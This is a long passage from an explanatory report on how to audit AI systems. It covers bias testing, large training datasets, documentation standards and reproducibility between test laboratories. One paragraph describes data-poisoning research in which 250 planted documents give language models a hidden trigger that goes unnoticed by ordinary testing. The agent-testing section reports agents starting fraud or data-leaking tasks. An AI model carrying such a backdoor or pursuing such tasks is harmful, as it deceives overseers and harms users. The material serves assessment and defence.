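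ISO/IEC also warns that a system can be unbiased for gender and race separately but biased for a combination of the two. Suppose there are equal numbers of melanomas from lighter-skinned men, darker-skinned men, lighter-skinned women and darker-skinned women. If sensitivity is 1.00 for darker-skinned men and lighter-skinned women but 0.80 for the other two groups, the average is 0.90 for men, for women, for lighter skin and for darker skin, so checking each characteristic alone would miss the difference.

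ISO/IEC published TS 12791 in October 2024. According to its final draft, test data "shall be representative". Training data must be representative too, unless the developer uses an algorithm designed to learn from unrepresentative data. The organisation must also measure data quality for each group at risk, including whether missing or corrupted data is spread evenly between groups. It must then compare the system's results for different groups and test extreme inputs for each group at risk. If the results differ, it must inform the relevant stakeholders and explain why.

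The organisation chooses its own measures and tolerances, but must set the tolerances before the evaluation and justify its acceptance criteria. Criteria for the system's outputs must be quantitative. These rules allow lenient tolerances. One developer could allow a gap of 2 percentage points in sensitivity and another a gap of 20, and both could conform if they documented their reasons. The draft also sets no minimum number of cases for each group.

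The requirement for representative test data is especially hard to check because ISO/IEC defines representativeness as a qualitative assessment. A buyer who wants a clear yes or no should specify the population, the groups, and the number of cases and minimum sensitivity for each group.

### Why bias checks need sensitive data

To compare results between groups, an evaluator has to know which group each person belongs to. Removing a characteristic from the data doesn't remove the bias, because other information can be correlated with it. In an example from TS 12791, a credit-rating system learns from data without gender or first names, but the developer keeps gender separately as metadata to test for bias. The final draft requires developers to provide a group identifier when the training data lacks one and they can identify the group from the available data.

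Developers can sometimes estimate group membership, such as skin type from a photograph, but errors in these estimates can hide a difference in the tool's performance between groups. Suppose only 70 per cent of the patients whom a program places in the darkest group belong there, and 5 per cent of the patients it places elsewhere also belong in that group. If the tool's true sensitivity is 0.80 for the darkest group and 0.95 for everyone else, the measured values would be about 0.85 and 0.94. The measured gap would be about 10 percentage points instead of 15, even if the program's errors were unrelated to the tool's mistakes.

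European data protection law gives extra protection to special categories of personal data, such as data about ethnic origin or health. Article 10(5) of the original AI Act let providers of high-risk systems process such data in exceptional cases, to the extent "strictly necessary" to detect and correct bias. Providers had to show that other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not work. They also had to restrict reuse and access, keep the data from other parties, delete it once they had corrected the bias or its retention period had ended, and record why they needed it.

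In June 2025, the European group drafting standards on data and bias was not working on Article 10(5). Davenport, who led the group, explained that the provision was a conditional permission rather than a requirement. The group also lacked earlier work to build on and members with the right knowledge. He asked how anyone could standardise "cannot be effectively fulfilled" and "strictly necessary", and invited help.

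These phrases are hard to turn into a test because they concern alternatives the developer didn't use. A standard could require the melanoma developer to try synthetic photographs or estimated skin types first and compare the results with a small sample of patients' own answers. That comparison could show that those methods failed, but not that every other method would fail. Obtaining the patients' answers could also require the permission the developer is trying to justify.

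The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a regulation that amends the AI Act, moved the permission and its conditions from Article 10(5) to a new Article 4a. The European Commission had proposed replacing "strictly necessary" with "necessary", according to *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026), a summary by the law firm Cuatrecasas. The EU's data protection bodies advised keeping the stricter test, as National Law Review reports, and Parliament and the Council kept it. The law still contains the phrases that troubled Davenport.

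The main change extends the permission to organisations that use high-risk systems, and to providers and users of other AI systems and models, if they meet the same conditions and the possible bias could endanger health or safety, harm fundamental rights or lead to illegal discrimination. A clinic that bought the melanoma tool could therefore check its results by ethnic origin. Article 4a does not require these additional organisations to run such checks. The amendments took effect on 27 July 2026, according to IAPP's *Rewriting the rules of AI*, but the AI Act's data requirements for high-risk systems will not apply until December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the type of system.

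The conditions that protect patients can make a bias check harder to repeat. If the developer can't share data on patients' ethnicity, an outside laboratory may have to rely on totals for each group. If the developer deletes the data after correcting the bias, it may be unable to repeat the check on the same patients for the next version of the tool. A standard could require the developer to keep counts of the melanomas and harmless lesions that the tool flagged and didn't flag in each group, as long as the groups are large enough that nobody can identify a patient from the figures.

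## How can a dataset too large to read be assessed?

Specialists could check all 10,000 of the melanoma developer's training photographs. The referral assistant is harder to assess because it runs on a language model that another company trained on billions of documents. *Olmo 3* (2025) describes one of the best-documented datasets of this kind, which the Allen Institute for AI assembled for its open language model of the same name. The mix for the main training stage contains 3.87 billion documents and 5.93 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words). Reading one document a minute without a break, a person would need more than 7,000 years to finish.

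Outside assessors often can't see the data at all. NIST acknowledges in its outline on testing that training data may be unavailable or "simply too extensive to review". In *What Carries Forward?*, Islam and Zaman (2026) checked the public documentation for 41 language models or groups of related models against 24 criteria. Developers adequately described the size of the training data for 37 of them, but its mix of subjects for only three and its mix of languages for only two. None met the criterion for outside access to the data, although 14 came with training code and enough information to reproduce the dataset. The audit covered only models whose parameters anyone can download, so it leaves out closed models such as GPT and Claude.

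### What a random sample can find

The simplest method is to draw documents at random and have people read them. Reviewers may notice faults that nobody thought to look for, and the sample gives an estimate of how common each fault is. However, it will usually miss anything rare. If *k* of the *N* documents are harmful, the chance that a sample of *n* contains at least one is about

1 − (1 − *k*/*N*)ⁿ.

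With 250 harmful documents among one billion and a sample of 10,000, the chance is 0.25 per cent.

| Harmful documents in one billion | Chance that a sample of 10,000 contains any | Sample needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 10 million | Almost 100% | 299 |
| 100,000 | 63% | about 30,000 |
| 10,000 | 9.5% | about 300,000 |
| 250 | 0.25% | about 12 million |

At one document a minute, one person would need more than 100 years of full-time work to read 12 million documents, and would also have to recognise a harmful document on sight. If a sample of 10,000 documents contains no harmful ones, the rule of three implies that the full billion documents could still contain up to 300,000. China's security requirements for generative AI set a sample size and a pass rate for such reviews, but such a rule can limit only common faults.

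### Why a few hundred documents can matter

ETSI's *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025) defines data poisoning as an attack that introduces malicious data into training datasets to compromise a system's performance or behaviour. Earlier research assumed that attackers would have to control a certain percentage of the data, which would become impractical as datasets grew. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025), Souly, Rando and colleagues trained 72 models with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters and found that an attack's success depended on the number of poisoned documents, not their percentage of the data. In these experiments, attacks with 100 poisoned documents failed, while 250 had a similar effect on models of every size, even though the largest model was trained on more than 20 times as much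 clean data as the smallest.

The poisoned models produced gibberish when a prompt contained a particular phrase and otherwise behaved normally, so an ordinary test would not have revealed the problem. It is less clear whether 250 documents would be enough to affect a leading model, because such models are much larger than 13 billion parameters and go through several further stages of training. In a related experiment, Souly and colleagues found that more training on clean data slowly weakened the effect.

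A standard that limits malicious material to a percentage of the data would be a poor defence against this attack. The 250 documents made up 0.0035 per cent of the smallest model's training tokens and 0.00016 per cent of the largest model's. With a limit of 0.001 per cent, the first dataset would fail and the second would pass, even though the attack worked on both models. A limit on the number of documents would make more sense, but no assessor could verify it by sampling. A standard can do more by controlling who can add or alter data before training. ETSI's document, a full European standard, includes principles on securing the supply chain, documenting data and testing.

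### Automatic classifiers

A program can examine every document, so it can find rare items if its developer knows what to look for. Suppose a classifier catches 95 per cent of harmful documents and wrongly flags 0.1 per cent of harmless ones. In a dataset of one billion documents, 250 of them harmful, it would catch about 238 and wrongly flag about a million. Reviewers would have to read about 4,200 flagged documents for each harmful one they found. This is still far better than random sampling, because the flagged documents would include nearly all the harmful ones, and a large developer could afford to have people read a million documents.

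Audits often combine a sample, a program and human reviewers. Hong, Hutson and colleagues (2025), in *A Common Pool of Privacy Problems*, studied a random 0.1 per cent (12.8 million items) of CommonPool, a public list of 12.8 billion web images with captions. To find CVs, they used software to read the text in each image and search it for words such as "resume". The search produced 3,770 candidates, of which 3,634 were still online. Reviewers examined these, found 805 legible CVs that did not look fake, and matched 168 of them to people with a public online presence. From this, the team estimated that the full dataset contains between 136,000 and 200,000 such CVs. The total number of CVs is probably higher, because the keyword search missed some and some people have no public profile.

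CommonPool's creators tried to protect privacy by detecting and blurring faces. The detector they chose found 90.5 per cent of faces when they compared it with one other. At that rate, it would miss about 95 million faces in every billion. Hong and colleagues estimate that the tool failed to blur faces in at least 100 million images. An error rate that looks acceptable in a test of a few thousand images can therefore leave millions of failures in a dataset of this size.

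Classifiers can also miss problems when they check only part of a document. To remove personal data from academic PDFs, Olmo 3's developers had a language model check the first page of each document. The filter removed 4.9 per cent of the documents, but a medical record on page five could have passed. The opposite error, removing harmless text, is easy to overlook because nobody sees the missing documents. One study that Islam and Zaman cite found that the filters for C4, a large web dataset, disproportionately removed text associated with minority identities. An assessor should therefore sample the rejected documents as well as the accepted ones.

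### Duplicates and known items

Another fault is that some documents appear many times. Olmo 3's developers removed duplicates in three steps, starting with exact copies, which made up 67 per cent of the web documents left after basic filtering. They then removed near-copies, such as the same article with a different header, and finally long passages that appeared in several documents. This reduced the collection from 38.7 billion documents to 9.7 billion. Experiments that Islam and Zaman cite show that removing duplicates makes a model less likely to reproduce its training text. Removing duplicates doesn't detect 250 harmful documents that all differ from one another. It also doesn't guarantee that a model is trained on each document only once. Olmo 3's developers later repeated some high-quality documents on purpose.

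Duplicate removal compares a dataset with itself. Assessors can also compare it with a list of known items, such as illegal images or test questions. For images, they usually compare hashes, which are short codes that a program calculates from each file. A cryptographic hash changes completely if a single pixel changes, so it finds only identical files. A perceptual hash stays similar when someone resizes or compresses an image, so it can find altered copies, but it also produces some false matches. Neither kind can find an image if no version of it is on the list.

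Developers often check training data for test questions by searching for long runs of identical words or characters, but this misses questions that have been reworded. Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026), in *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, looked for reworded questions in Olmo 3's training data. They converted each text into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, found the closest matches to each test question, and asked a language model whether each match posed the same task as the question. They searched 1 per cent of the data from the main stages of training and all the data from later stages. No standard method would have removed more than 6.5 per cent of the reworded duplicates they found.

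The language model that judged the matches made mistakes too. On 190 pairs that the researchers had labelled, it identified at least 96 per cent of the clearest duplicates, missed up to 30 per cent of a looser kind, and mistook up to 5.5 per cent of non-duplicates for duplicates. Spiesberger and colleagues report that every question in MBPP, a set of short programming tasks, had at least one duplicate among its 100 closest matches in each training dataset. But a model with a 5.5 per cent false alarm rate would flag at least one of 100 unrelated texts 99.7 per cent of the time if its errors were independent (1 − 0.945¹⁰⁰). The finding therefore depends heavily on a second check, in which a stronger model reviewed the flagged pairs.

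Searching by meaning also takes a lot of computing power. The team needed two days on eight high-end processors to convert 260 gigabytes of text. At that speed, the 36.5 terabytes in Olmo 3's pool of web pages would take about nine months. A large developer could use hundreds of processors and finish in a few days, but few outside assessors could. Faster tools may help. *SoftMatcha 2* (2026) describes one that searches trillion-word collections for inexact matches, and lists 36 cases of benchmark contamination that only the inexact search flagged.

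### The audit of LAION-5B

The best-known audit of a web-scale dataset relied largely on lists of known items. The audit covered LAION-5B, an index of 5.8 billion links to captioned images that the non-profit organisation LAION released in 2022. Developers used parts of it to train image generators such as Stable Diffusion. In *Identifying and Eliminating CSAM in Generative ML Training Data and Models*, Thiel (2023) reported that the index included links to child sexual abuse material. He combined both kinds of hash matching with classifiers and searches for similar images. He identified 3,226 suspected cases, and outside bodies confirmed 1,008 of them, according to 404 Media's *Largest Dataset Powering AI Images Removed After Discovery of Child Sexual Abuse*. The researchers did not look at the images but reported matches to child protection organisations, as Stanford Internet Observatory's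 *Investigation Finds AI Image Generation Models Trained on Child Abuse* explains. A random sample of 10,000 links would have had only a 0.17 per cent chance of including any of the 1,008.

LAION withdrew the dataset on 19 December 2023. LAION (2024) describes how it then compared the index with 16.2 million hashes from child protection organisations, removed 2,236 links and released a cleaned version, Re-LAION-5B, in August 2024. It didn't have to open any of the links, because it had stored a hash of every image in early 2023. LAION had filtered the original dataset before releasing it, but later concluded that filters alone are not reliable enough.

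LAION calls 2,236 an upper limit on the number of links to suspected abuse material, since many of the links were probably dead. But the limit applies only to material that the organisations already knew about. LAION also removed about 65 million links that its filters rated as suspicious, which may have included some abuse material that the organisations did not know about. Removing links did not change the models that developers had already trained on the old version. LAION could only urge people who still had copies to clean or replace them.

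Amazon, Google, OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic all told Bloomberg that they scan their training data for child sexual abuse material, according to The Star's *Amazon found ‘high volume’ of child sex abuse material in AI training* (2026). The US clearinghouse that collects reports of this material received more than a million related to AI in 2025, most of them from Amazon. Amazon removed the material before training, but acknowledged that it had deliberately set a broad matching threshold, which produced a high percentage of false positives. It also had no details of where the images came from, so the clearinghouse could not act on Amazon's reports. Developers who are required to scan training data should therefore also have to record the source of each item. A July 2025 bill in the US Congress would direct NIST to develop a voluntary framework for detecting, removing and reporting this material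 in datasets.

### Assessing the process in place of the data

An assessor can also examine how the developer collected and filtered the documents. *Olmo 3* gives enough detail for this. The developers began with 252.6 billion web documents and removed 84.6 per cent of them with filters for spam, length, repetition and language. They kept only documents that a program identified as English, so a clinic with many Spanish-speaking patients has reason to test a model trained on this data in Spanish before using it. *OPEN-1B* (2026) describes a smaller dataset of about 450 billion tokens, built from four public sources with three filters. Its developers disclose that they removed no further duplicates, so an assessor can tell without opening the data that near-copies shared by two of the sources remain.

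A well-documented process can still fail. Olmo 3's developers screened their data for test questions, but Spiesberger and colleagues found that a dataset for a later stage of training contained exact copies of at least 49.5 per cent of the questions in ZebraLogic, a benchmark of logic puzzles on which the developers had reported Olmo 3's score. The developers have since corrected the error, which outsiders could find only because the dataset was public.

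An assessor with access to the data can check some processing steps by repeating them on a sample. For example, the assessor could draw 1,000 documents at random from the original collection, run the developer's filters on them and compare the results with the developer's own. If all 1,000 match, the assessor can be 95 per cent confident that the developer treated no more than 0.3 per cent of documents differently. A sample can't be used to check duplicate removal in this way, because whether a document is a duplicate depends on all the others. To estimate how much a filter misses, the assessor can add known harmful items to a copy of the data and count how many the filter catches. The result applies only to items similar to those added.

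Some questions are easier to answer for whole websites than for individual documents. *How Do Data Owners Say No?* (2025) examined whether the owners of CommonPool's images had objected to scraping or AI training, checking both individual items and the sites that host them. It used subsets of 12.8 million and 128 million items to see whether results from the smaller one held in the larger.

### What can each party do?

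| Party | What a standard can require | What can remain hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | Scan every item against lists of known material; keep a source and a hash for each item; measure each filter's errors; keep samples of rejected documents | Harmful items that are on no list and look ordinary |
| Assessor with full access | Choose the random samples; repeat the filtering; search for test questions that the developer did not choose | The same items, and any changes the developer made before giving access |
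| Assessor with only a summary | Check that the summary is complete and consistent; test the finished model | Nearly everything about individual documents, including whether the developer followed the process |

Full access is less useful if the data has changed since training. CommonPool is a list of links, and when Hong and colleagues downloaded their sample in April 2025, 21.4 per cent of the links failed. Other links may have led to different images from those that earlier users downloaded. If a developer keeps a hash of each item, as LAION did, an assessor can check that the files are the same.

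The EU's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training content, but a summary can't show that a dataset contains no harmful documents. Testing the model helps, but it can miss poisoned data because a poisoned model can behave normally until someone uses a particular phrase. When a developer can't share its data, a standard could have the assessor supply hashes or test questions. The developer would then search the full dataset for them under the assessor's supervision and report the number of matches. The assessor could check that the search works by secretly including some items known to be in the data.

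## What must be recorded so that someone else can check the result?

An assessor who can't open a training dataset depends on what its developer wrote down, and a hospital that reads a test report depends on the tester in the same way. A general description helps readers decide whether a dataset or a test is relevant to them. To check a result, a second assessor needs enough detail to identify the same data, repeat the steps and recalculate the figures. For the melanoma tool, that could mean the following:

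| Question | Record of the training photographs | Report of the sensitivity test |
|---|---|---|
| What exactly does it describe? | Version 3 of the dataset, with a hash of every file | Version 2.1 of the tool, its threshold, and a hash of every test photograph |
| Where did it come from? | Clinics, dates, cameras and patients' consent | Who ran the test, when, and who paid for it |
| What did people change? | Photographs they removed, labels they corrected, and why | Every change to the test protocol |
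| How good is it? | Label error rates for each class, and the method of checking | The four counts (TP, FN, FP and TN) for each group of patients, with intervals |
| What is missing? | Unknown skin types, and groups with few photographs | Rejected photographs, failed attempts and properties nobody tested |
| Can someone recalculate it? | Every annotator's labels | The tool's answer and the reference diagnosis for each lesion, with the scoring program |

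Developers are most likely to leave out the last row because it takes up far more space than a summary. An assessor who has only the four counts can check only the arithmetic. Having one line for each lesion also lets the assessor look for patients who appear twice, count rejected photographs differently or compare clinics.

Changes to a protocol are also easy to lose, because the final version looks complete without them. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science recommends that evaluators who refine their prompts or marking scheme document what they changed, why, and how it affected the results. An entry for the referral assistant might read: "Prompt 7 tells the assistant that medical letters are safe to open. Refusals fell from 9 to 2 of 75 bookings."

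### From datasheets to a draft standard

*Datasheets for Datasets* (Gebru, Morgenstern and colleagues, 2018) proposed a standard record for datasets, modelled on the sheets that list an electronic component's operating limits and test results. A datasheet records why the dataset was created, what it contains, how it was collected and cleaned, what it should be used for, and how it will be distributed and maintained. *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (Mitchell, Wu and colleagues, 2019) proposed a similar record for models. A model card is a short document that gives the model's intended use and its test results, broken down by group where that matters.

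Many other templates followed. NIST's *Proposed Zero Draft for a Standard on Documentation of AI Datasets* (2025), an outline for the agency's first zero draft, notes that existing templates and guidelines do not clearly align with one another. So two developers can document their data carefully and still produce records that a buyer can't easily compare.

The full draft, NIST AI 300-1, appeared in July 2026, and NIST took comments until 16 September, according to ANSI's *NIST Seeks Public Comments on Initial “Zero Draft” for AI Documentation* (2026). The draft contains one template for datasets and one for models, both meant for public documentation. If a document includes information that a template field covers, the developer has to put that information, or a reference to it, in the field. This makes records easier to search and compare, but it doesn't require developers to disclose much.

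### Seven fields, one of them required

The dataset template has seven main fields. The draft also has a stricter "default profile", which adds more detailed fields and changes some rules.

| Field | Basic template | Default profile |
|---|---|---|
| Identifying descriptors | Required | Required |
| Intended use | Optional | Recommended if the dataset has a defined task or limitations that users might not notice |
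| Usage rights and restrictions | Optional | Required if outsiders can obtain the dataset under specific terms; otherwise recommended |
| Composition and provenance | Recommended | Required |
| Evaluation | Optional | Required if the dataset has a defined task, or if people have publicly traced harm to it or to similar datasets |
| Maintenance and monitoring | Optional | Recommended in some cases, such as when the developer expects regular updates |
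| Dataset governance | Recommended | Recommended |

Under the basic template, the melanoma developer could publish a single line: "Skin-lesion photographs for general practice, version 3, released on 4 May 2026." If that line is enough to tell the dataset apart from others, the document conforms, even though a buyer would learn nothing from it about wrong labels, missing skin types or duplicate patients. The model template has eight main fields and likewise requires only the identifying descriptors.

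Amironesei and Dunietz, who wrote the draft, explain that they made the basic templates as flexible as possible to suit every kind of organisation and dataset. That is reasonable for a voluntary document, since developers can ignore one that requires too much. The drawback is that a buyer may take "conforms to the NIST template" as evidence of quality. The draft reduces this risk by requiring anyone who claims conformity to say whether they followed the basic template or a particular profile, so a buyer should always ask which.

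### What a profile can add

A profile adapts the templates to a particular use, such as medicine, or to a level of risk or a region. Anyone can write one. A profile can add fields, set conditions for them and specify what they must contain. It can also make an optional field recommended or required, but it can't relax the basic template. Amironesei and Dunietz expect that a profile for medical datasets would probably require a privacy policy, while one for pictures of the night sky would leave it optional.

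Because the melanoma dataset has a defined task, the default profile would require its developer to describe how it assessed the dataset's quality and suitability, including whether the distribution of the data is adequate. This requirement would not apply to a collection of web pages with no particular task. The profile also sets no minimum amount of evidence. A developer could complete the field with "We checked ten labels at random and found no errors", although that result is compatible with an error rate of up to 26 per cent at 95 per cent confidence (1 − 0.05^(1/10)).

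Several items that a second assessor would want are optional even in the default profile, including the dataset's size, sampling procedure, methods of finding wrong labels, hashes and list of changes since release. For models, test results are only recommended, and confidence intervals and outside evaluations are optional. A model's documentation can also describe its training data using the default profile for datasets, but the provider may relax that profile's requirements if it doesn't have the information or can't reveal it. The developer of a closed language model could therefore conform while keeping most facts about its data secret.

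Dermatologists or a hospital group could write a stricter profile for skin photographs. It might require reporting the number of melanomas for each skin type, the share of labels in each class that a second specialist rejected, and the method of choosing which labels to check. A certification scheme can also make a profile's recommendations mandatory without changing the profile.

### Why a public record leaves things out

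The draft lists several trade-offs in recording more detail. Details about the patients in a dataset can help a buyer judge whether it suits a clinic, but they can also reveal who those patients are. Evaluation results that help a customer choose a model can also help an attacker find its weak points. A longer document is harder to understand, costs more to write, and gives the developer more to update with each new version. NIST also recommends documenting continuously during development, which produces better records but takes staff time.

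Amironesei and Dunietz leave each organisation to settle these conflicts according to its own objectives. They suggest writing different versions for different readers, which makes documents easier to follow but takes more work. They also expect internal records to be more thorough than public ones.

With this approach, readers can't tell why something is missing. A developer might leave out label error rates because they would expose patients, because nobody measured them or because they were embarrassing. A profile could allow a short public version, provided that it lists what the developer withheld and why, and that the developer shows the full record to an assessor who agrees to keep it confidential.

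### The EU's summary of training content

The European Union's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of the content used to train them. The European Commission published a three-part template for this summary in July 2025. The first part identifies the provider and the model and gives the types and approximate amounts of data. The second lists the sources, including public datasets, licensed data, scraped websites, users' data and synthetic data. The third describes how the provider respected copyright holders' objections and removed illegal content.

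For scraped data, a large provider has to list the top 10 per cent of internet domains by the amount of content it took from them. A newspaper can look for its website on that list, but the owner of a small blog probably won't find theirs even if the provider scraped all of it. The provider also reports amounts in broad ranges. One range for text runs from 1 billion to 10 trillion tokens, so Olmo 3's 5.93 trillion would fall into the same range as a dataset a thousandth of its size.

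The EU summary is mainly meant to help people such as copyright holders exercise their legal rights, and its template suits that purpose better than quality assessment. The template doesn't require label error rates, the share of duplicates or the results of a search for test questions in the data. NIST's default profile has places for this information but is voluntary. A developer could use the EU summary to list sources and a NIST profile to record evidence of quality.

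### Does a record of the model describe the system?

NIST's templates cover datasets and models but not complete AI systems. The draft defines a model as its architecture and parameters, and excludes the software that processes its output. The melanoma tool's threshold would probably count as part of that software, so the model's document could be complete without the setting that determines how many melanomas the tool misses.

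The Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT), a US advocacy group, objected to this limit when it commented on the 2025 outline. CADE Project's *The Center for Democracy & Technology calls for stronger system-level guidance* reports CDT's argument that many of the most serious risks come from how components interact. For example, the referral assistant's language model and the clinic's patient database could both be thoroughly documented, yet the assistant could still send a letter to the wrong person because of how the software connects them.

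NIST explained in the outline that documenting systems raises further questions, such as how several models interact and how goals differ between uses. It also said that researchers and companies have studied and practised system documentation less. CDT replied that it had found several research frameworks for system documentation, and asked NIST at least to acknowledge its importance and commit to it as future work. The July draft still does not cover systems and leaves them to future work. NIST also told reviewers that it had found no principled way to include some components, such as the filters that check a chatbot's answers, without including the whole system.

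NIST has a good reason to wait before standardising a full template for systems, but buyers still need basic facts in the meantime. The draft lets developers add their own main fields. The melanoma developer could add one for the threshold, the camera and the device that runs the tool, and a profile could make that field compulsory.

### Do two assessors reach the same verdict?

Even a detailed record doesn't guarantee that a second assessor will get the same result. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes (2024) tested this in October and November 2024, when government institutes in Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States ran the same public benchmarks on the same model, Meta's Llama 3.1 405B. The benchmarks included GSM8K, which tests mathematics, and SQuAD2.0, which tests reading comprehension and includes some questions that the text doesn't answer.

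| Benchmark | Singapore | United Kingdom | United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, share of correct answers | 89.9%, later corrected to 96.2% | 94.8% | 96.4% |
| SQuAD2.0, F1 score (combines precision and recall) | 77.5 | 73.3 | 82.7 |

On GSM8K, all three institutes showed the model eight worked examples and asked it to reason step by step. Singapore and the United States used the same examples, but their first results differed by 6.5 percentage points. The teams found the causes only after sharing their code and the model's full answers. Their programs extracted the final answer from the text differently, and the teams had set different limits on the length of the model's reasoning. A reader who looked only at the margins given with the UK and US results, 0.6 and 0.5 points, would not have expected such a gap.

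If a standard had required a score of at least 95 per cent, the model would have passed in the United States and failed in the United Kingdom. In Singapore it would have failed at first, then passed after the correction.

The teams' SQuAD2.0 scores differed for a different reason. The teams deliberately chose different prompts to see how much the choice mattered. The US team asked for step-by-step reasoning and spent extra time refining detailed instructions, while the other two used basic ones. None of the three scores is wrong. The institutes discussed registering a test plan in advance, which would have revealed such differences before anyone ran the model.

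*Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources, 2025) describes a second exercise, which examined how well models follow safety rules in different languages. The third tested agents. In its main strand, two agents attempted 156 tasks, some involving fraud or leaking private information, in each of nine languages. *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports how often people and two judge models disagreed on whether an agent had behaved safely.

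In UK AISI's *International joint testing exercise*, Singapore ran the main tests and participants in other countries marked the results in their own languages. The exercise therefore does not compare laboratories, but it does show how much a verdict can depend on who or what gives it. One judge model's verdicts differed from the human annotators' on 15 to 36 per cent of tasks, depending on the language, with an average of about 23 per cent. The other's differed on 23 to 41 per cent, with an average of about 28 per cent. Some agents began a harmful task and then stopped to ask a question. People marked this as a failure, while a judge model sometimes marked it as a pass because the agent had not finished the task.

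Annotators also disagreed with one another, for example about whether an agent may send personal data to a doctor without removing the patient's name. Some tried to give every task a pass or a fail, while others more readily marked difficult cases "not applicable". Seah and colleagues excluded those cases when they calculated disagreement, which could change the result. Suppose an annotator and a judge model disagree on 36 of 156 tasks, or 23 per cent. If the annotator marks 16 of those 36 as not applicable, the rate falls to 20 of 140, or 14 per cent, although the judge model is no better. A test report should therefore give the number of cases each annotator marked "not applicable".

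The exercise also shows why raw results matter. In its cybersecurity strand, the detailed analysis shows that one agent, Model E, did worse at higher temperatures. Its average score on one benchmark fell by 39 per cent between the lowest setting and the highest. But the list of key findings states the opposite, that Model F declined and Model E was largely unaffected, and UK AISI's summary repeats this. The detailed figures make it fairly clear that the list is wrong, which someone who read only the summary could not discover.

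Seah and colleagues also found faults in the test environment by reading the agents' records. The instructions for one task named a file "encrypt.txt" when the real file was "encrypt.py". This error alone caused four of ten attempts to fail, and a reader who saw only the scores would have attributed those failures to the agent.

### How other laboratories secure agreement

Laboratories that test water, blood or steel have dealt with such disagreements for decades. Many work under ISO/IEC 17025, the international standard for the competence of testing and calibration laboratories. An accreditation body sends experts to check a laboratory's staff, equipment and methods, and grants accreditation for particular tests, so accreditation for measuring lead in water doesn't cover lead in paint. The standard requires records detailed enough for someone to repeat the work under conditions as close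 as possible to the original. If the laboratory corrects a record, it has to keep the earlier version.

A laboratory can check its own measurements with reference materials, which are samples with a known value, such as a bottle of water with a certified concentration of lead. If the certificate gives 10 micrograms per litre and the laboratory measures 12, it should look for a fault before it tests any customer's water.

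Laboratories also take part in comparisons in which an organiser sends portions of the same sample to all of them. A common way to score each result is

*z* = (*x* − *X*) / σ,

where *x* is the laboratory's result, *X* is the accepted value and σ is the standard deviation that the organiser considers acceptable for the test. A score between −2 and 2 is satisfactory, and one beyond 3 in either direction calls for an investigation. With an accepted value of 10 and a σ of 0.5, a laboratory that reports 11.8 gets a *z* of 3.6.

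Comparisons between laboratories also test the method. If competent laboratories follow the written procedure and still disagree, the procedure probably leaves too much open. Statisticians describe the disagreement with the reproducibility limit, the largest difference to expect between two laboratories' results in 95 per cent of cases. It is about 2.8 times the standard deviation between laboratories (1.96 × √2). The three SQuAD2.0 scores have a standard deviation of 4.7 points, so the limit is 13 points. Three laboratories are too few for a reliable figure, and these three varied their prompts deliberately. Still, a committee that publishes a test method for AI should measure and state this limit. If it were 0.05 for the melanoma test, a tool could score 0.92 in one laboratory and 0.87 in another without either laboratory having made a mistake.

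An open model can serve as a reference material because its parameters don't change. A new laboratory could run Llama 3.1 on GSM8K first, and would know from a score of 89.9 per cent that something was wrong. For the melanoma test, an organiser could send every laboratory the same frozen copy of a tool and the same photographs with confirmed diagnoses.

Closed models make poor references, since the provider can change or withdraw them. Reference photographs lose their value once developers can train on them, so the organiser would need a steady supply of new ones. Accreditation also can't make a badly chosen test measure what it is meant to measure.

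### New York City's bias audits

All these methods assume that somebody keeps a record and somebody else looks at it. New York City's Local Law 144 shows what can happen when one of them doesn't. The law covers software that scores or ranks people for hiring or promotion. According to the NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Automated Employment Decision Tools (AEDT)*, an employer may not use such a tool unless it has had a bias audit within the past year, information about the audit is public, and candidates have received certain notices. The city began enforcing the law on 5 July 2023.

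An independent auditor has to calculate an impact ratio for each race and gender category by dividing the category's selection rate by the highest selection rate of any category. If a tool selects 20 per cent of men and 15 per cent of women, the ratio for women is 0.75. The formula is precise, but *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) points out that the city's rules leave the auditor to decide how to gain access to the tool, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it.

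*Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions* (2024) reports that researchers counted only nineteen audits in the first six months. For *Null Compliance* (2024), student investigators checked 391 employers and found audit reports from 18 of them, less than 5 per cent, and notices to candidates from 13. These figures don't show that the other employers broke the law. Some probably used no such software. Employers also decide for themselves whether the law covers their tools, so one could conclude that its software didn't influence decisions enough to count, and publish nothing. An outsider therefore can't tell a violation from an exemption, and the study's title refers to this uncertainty.

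Officials had trouble too. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, called the city's enforcement "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The city had reviewed 32 companies and found one problem. *NYC Local Law 144 Enforcement Is Ramping Up in 2026* reports that state auditors found at least 17. This gap is far larger than any between the three AI institutes, even though the question, whether companies had published what the law required, was much simpler.

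The city had received only two complaints in two years, but this is weak evidence of compliance. According to the Comptroller's summary, reprinted by 100 Percent Bronx (2025), applicants were often unaware that a tool had screened them, and the city struggled to identify violations when employers didn't disclose their use of AI or publish an audit. The city has since agreed to adopt most of the Comptroller's recommendations (Timko and Schmidt, *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*).

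The law's main gap is that an employer who decides it doesn't apply doesn't have to record anything. A standard or law could require every employer above a certain size to file a short statement that lists its hiring software and either links to an audit or explains why none is needed. Inspectors could then check a random sample of the explanations, and a missing statement would itself be a violation that anyone could see.

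## How is the European Union turning legal wording into checkable requirements?

The European Union's AI Act covers many more uses of AI than New York's hiring law, but it contains almost no formulas like the one in that law. This is because it follows an approach that the EU has used for product safety since 1985. The law sets out what a product has to achieve, which the European Commission calls "essential requirements", and European standards supply the technical detail. The Act therefore doesn't specify how many test cases a developer needs.

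The strictest technical rules apply to high-risk systems, which could seriously harm people's health, safety or fundamental rights. Hiring software is one example. The melanoma tool would probably be another, because it is a medical device that needs an outside check before anyone can sell it.

### What the Act requires

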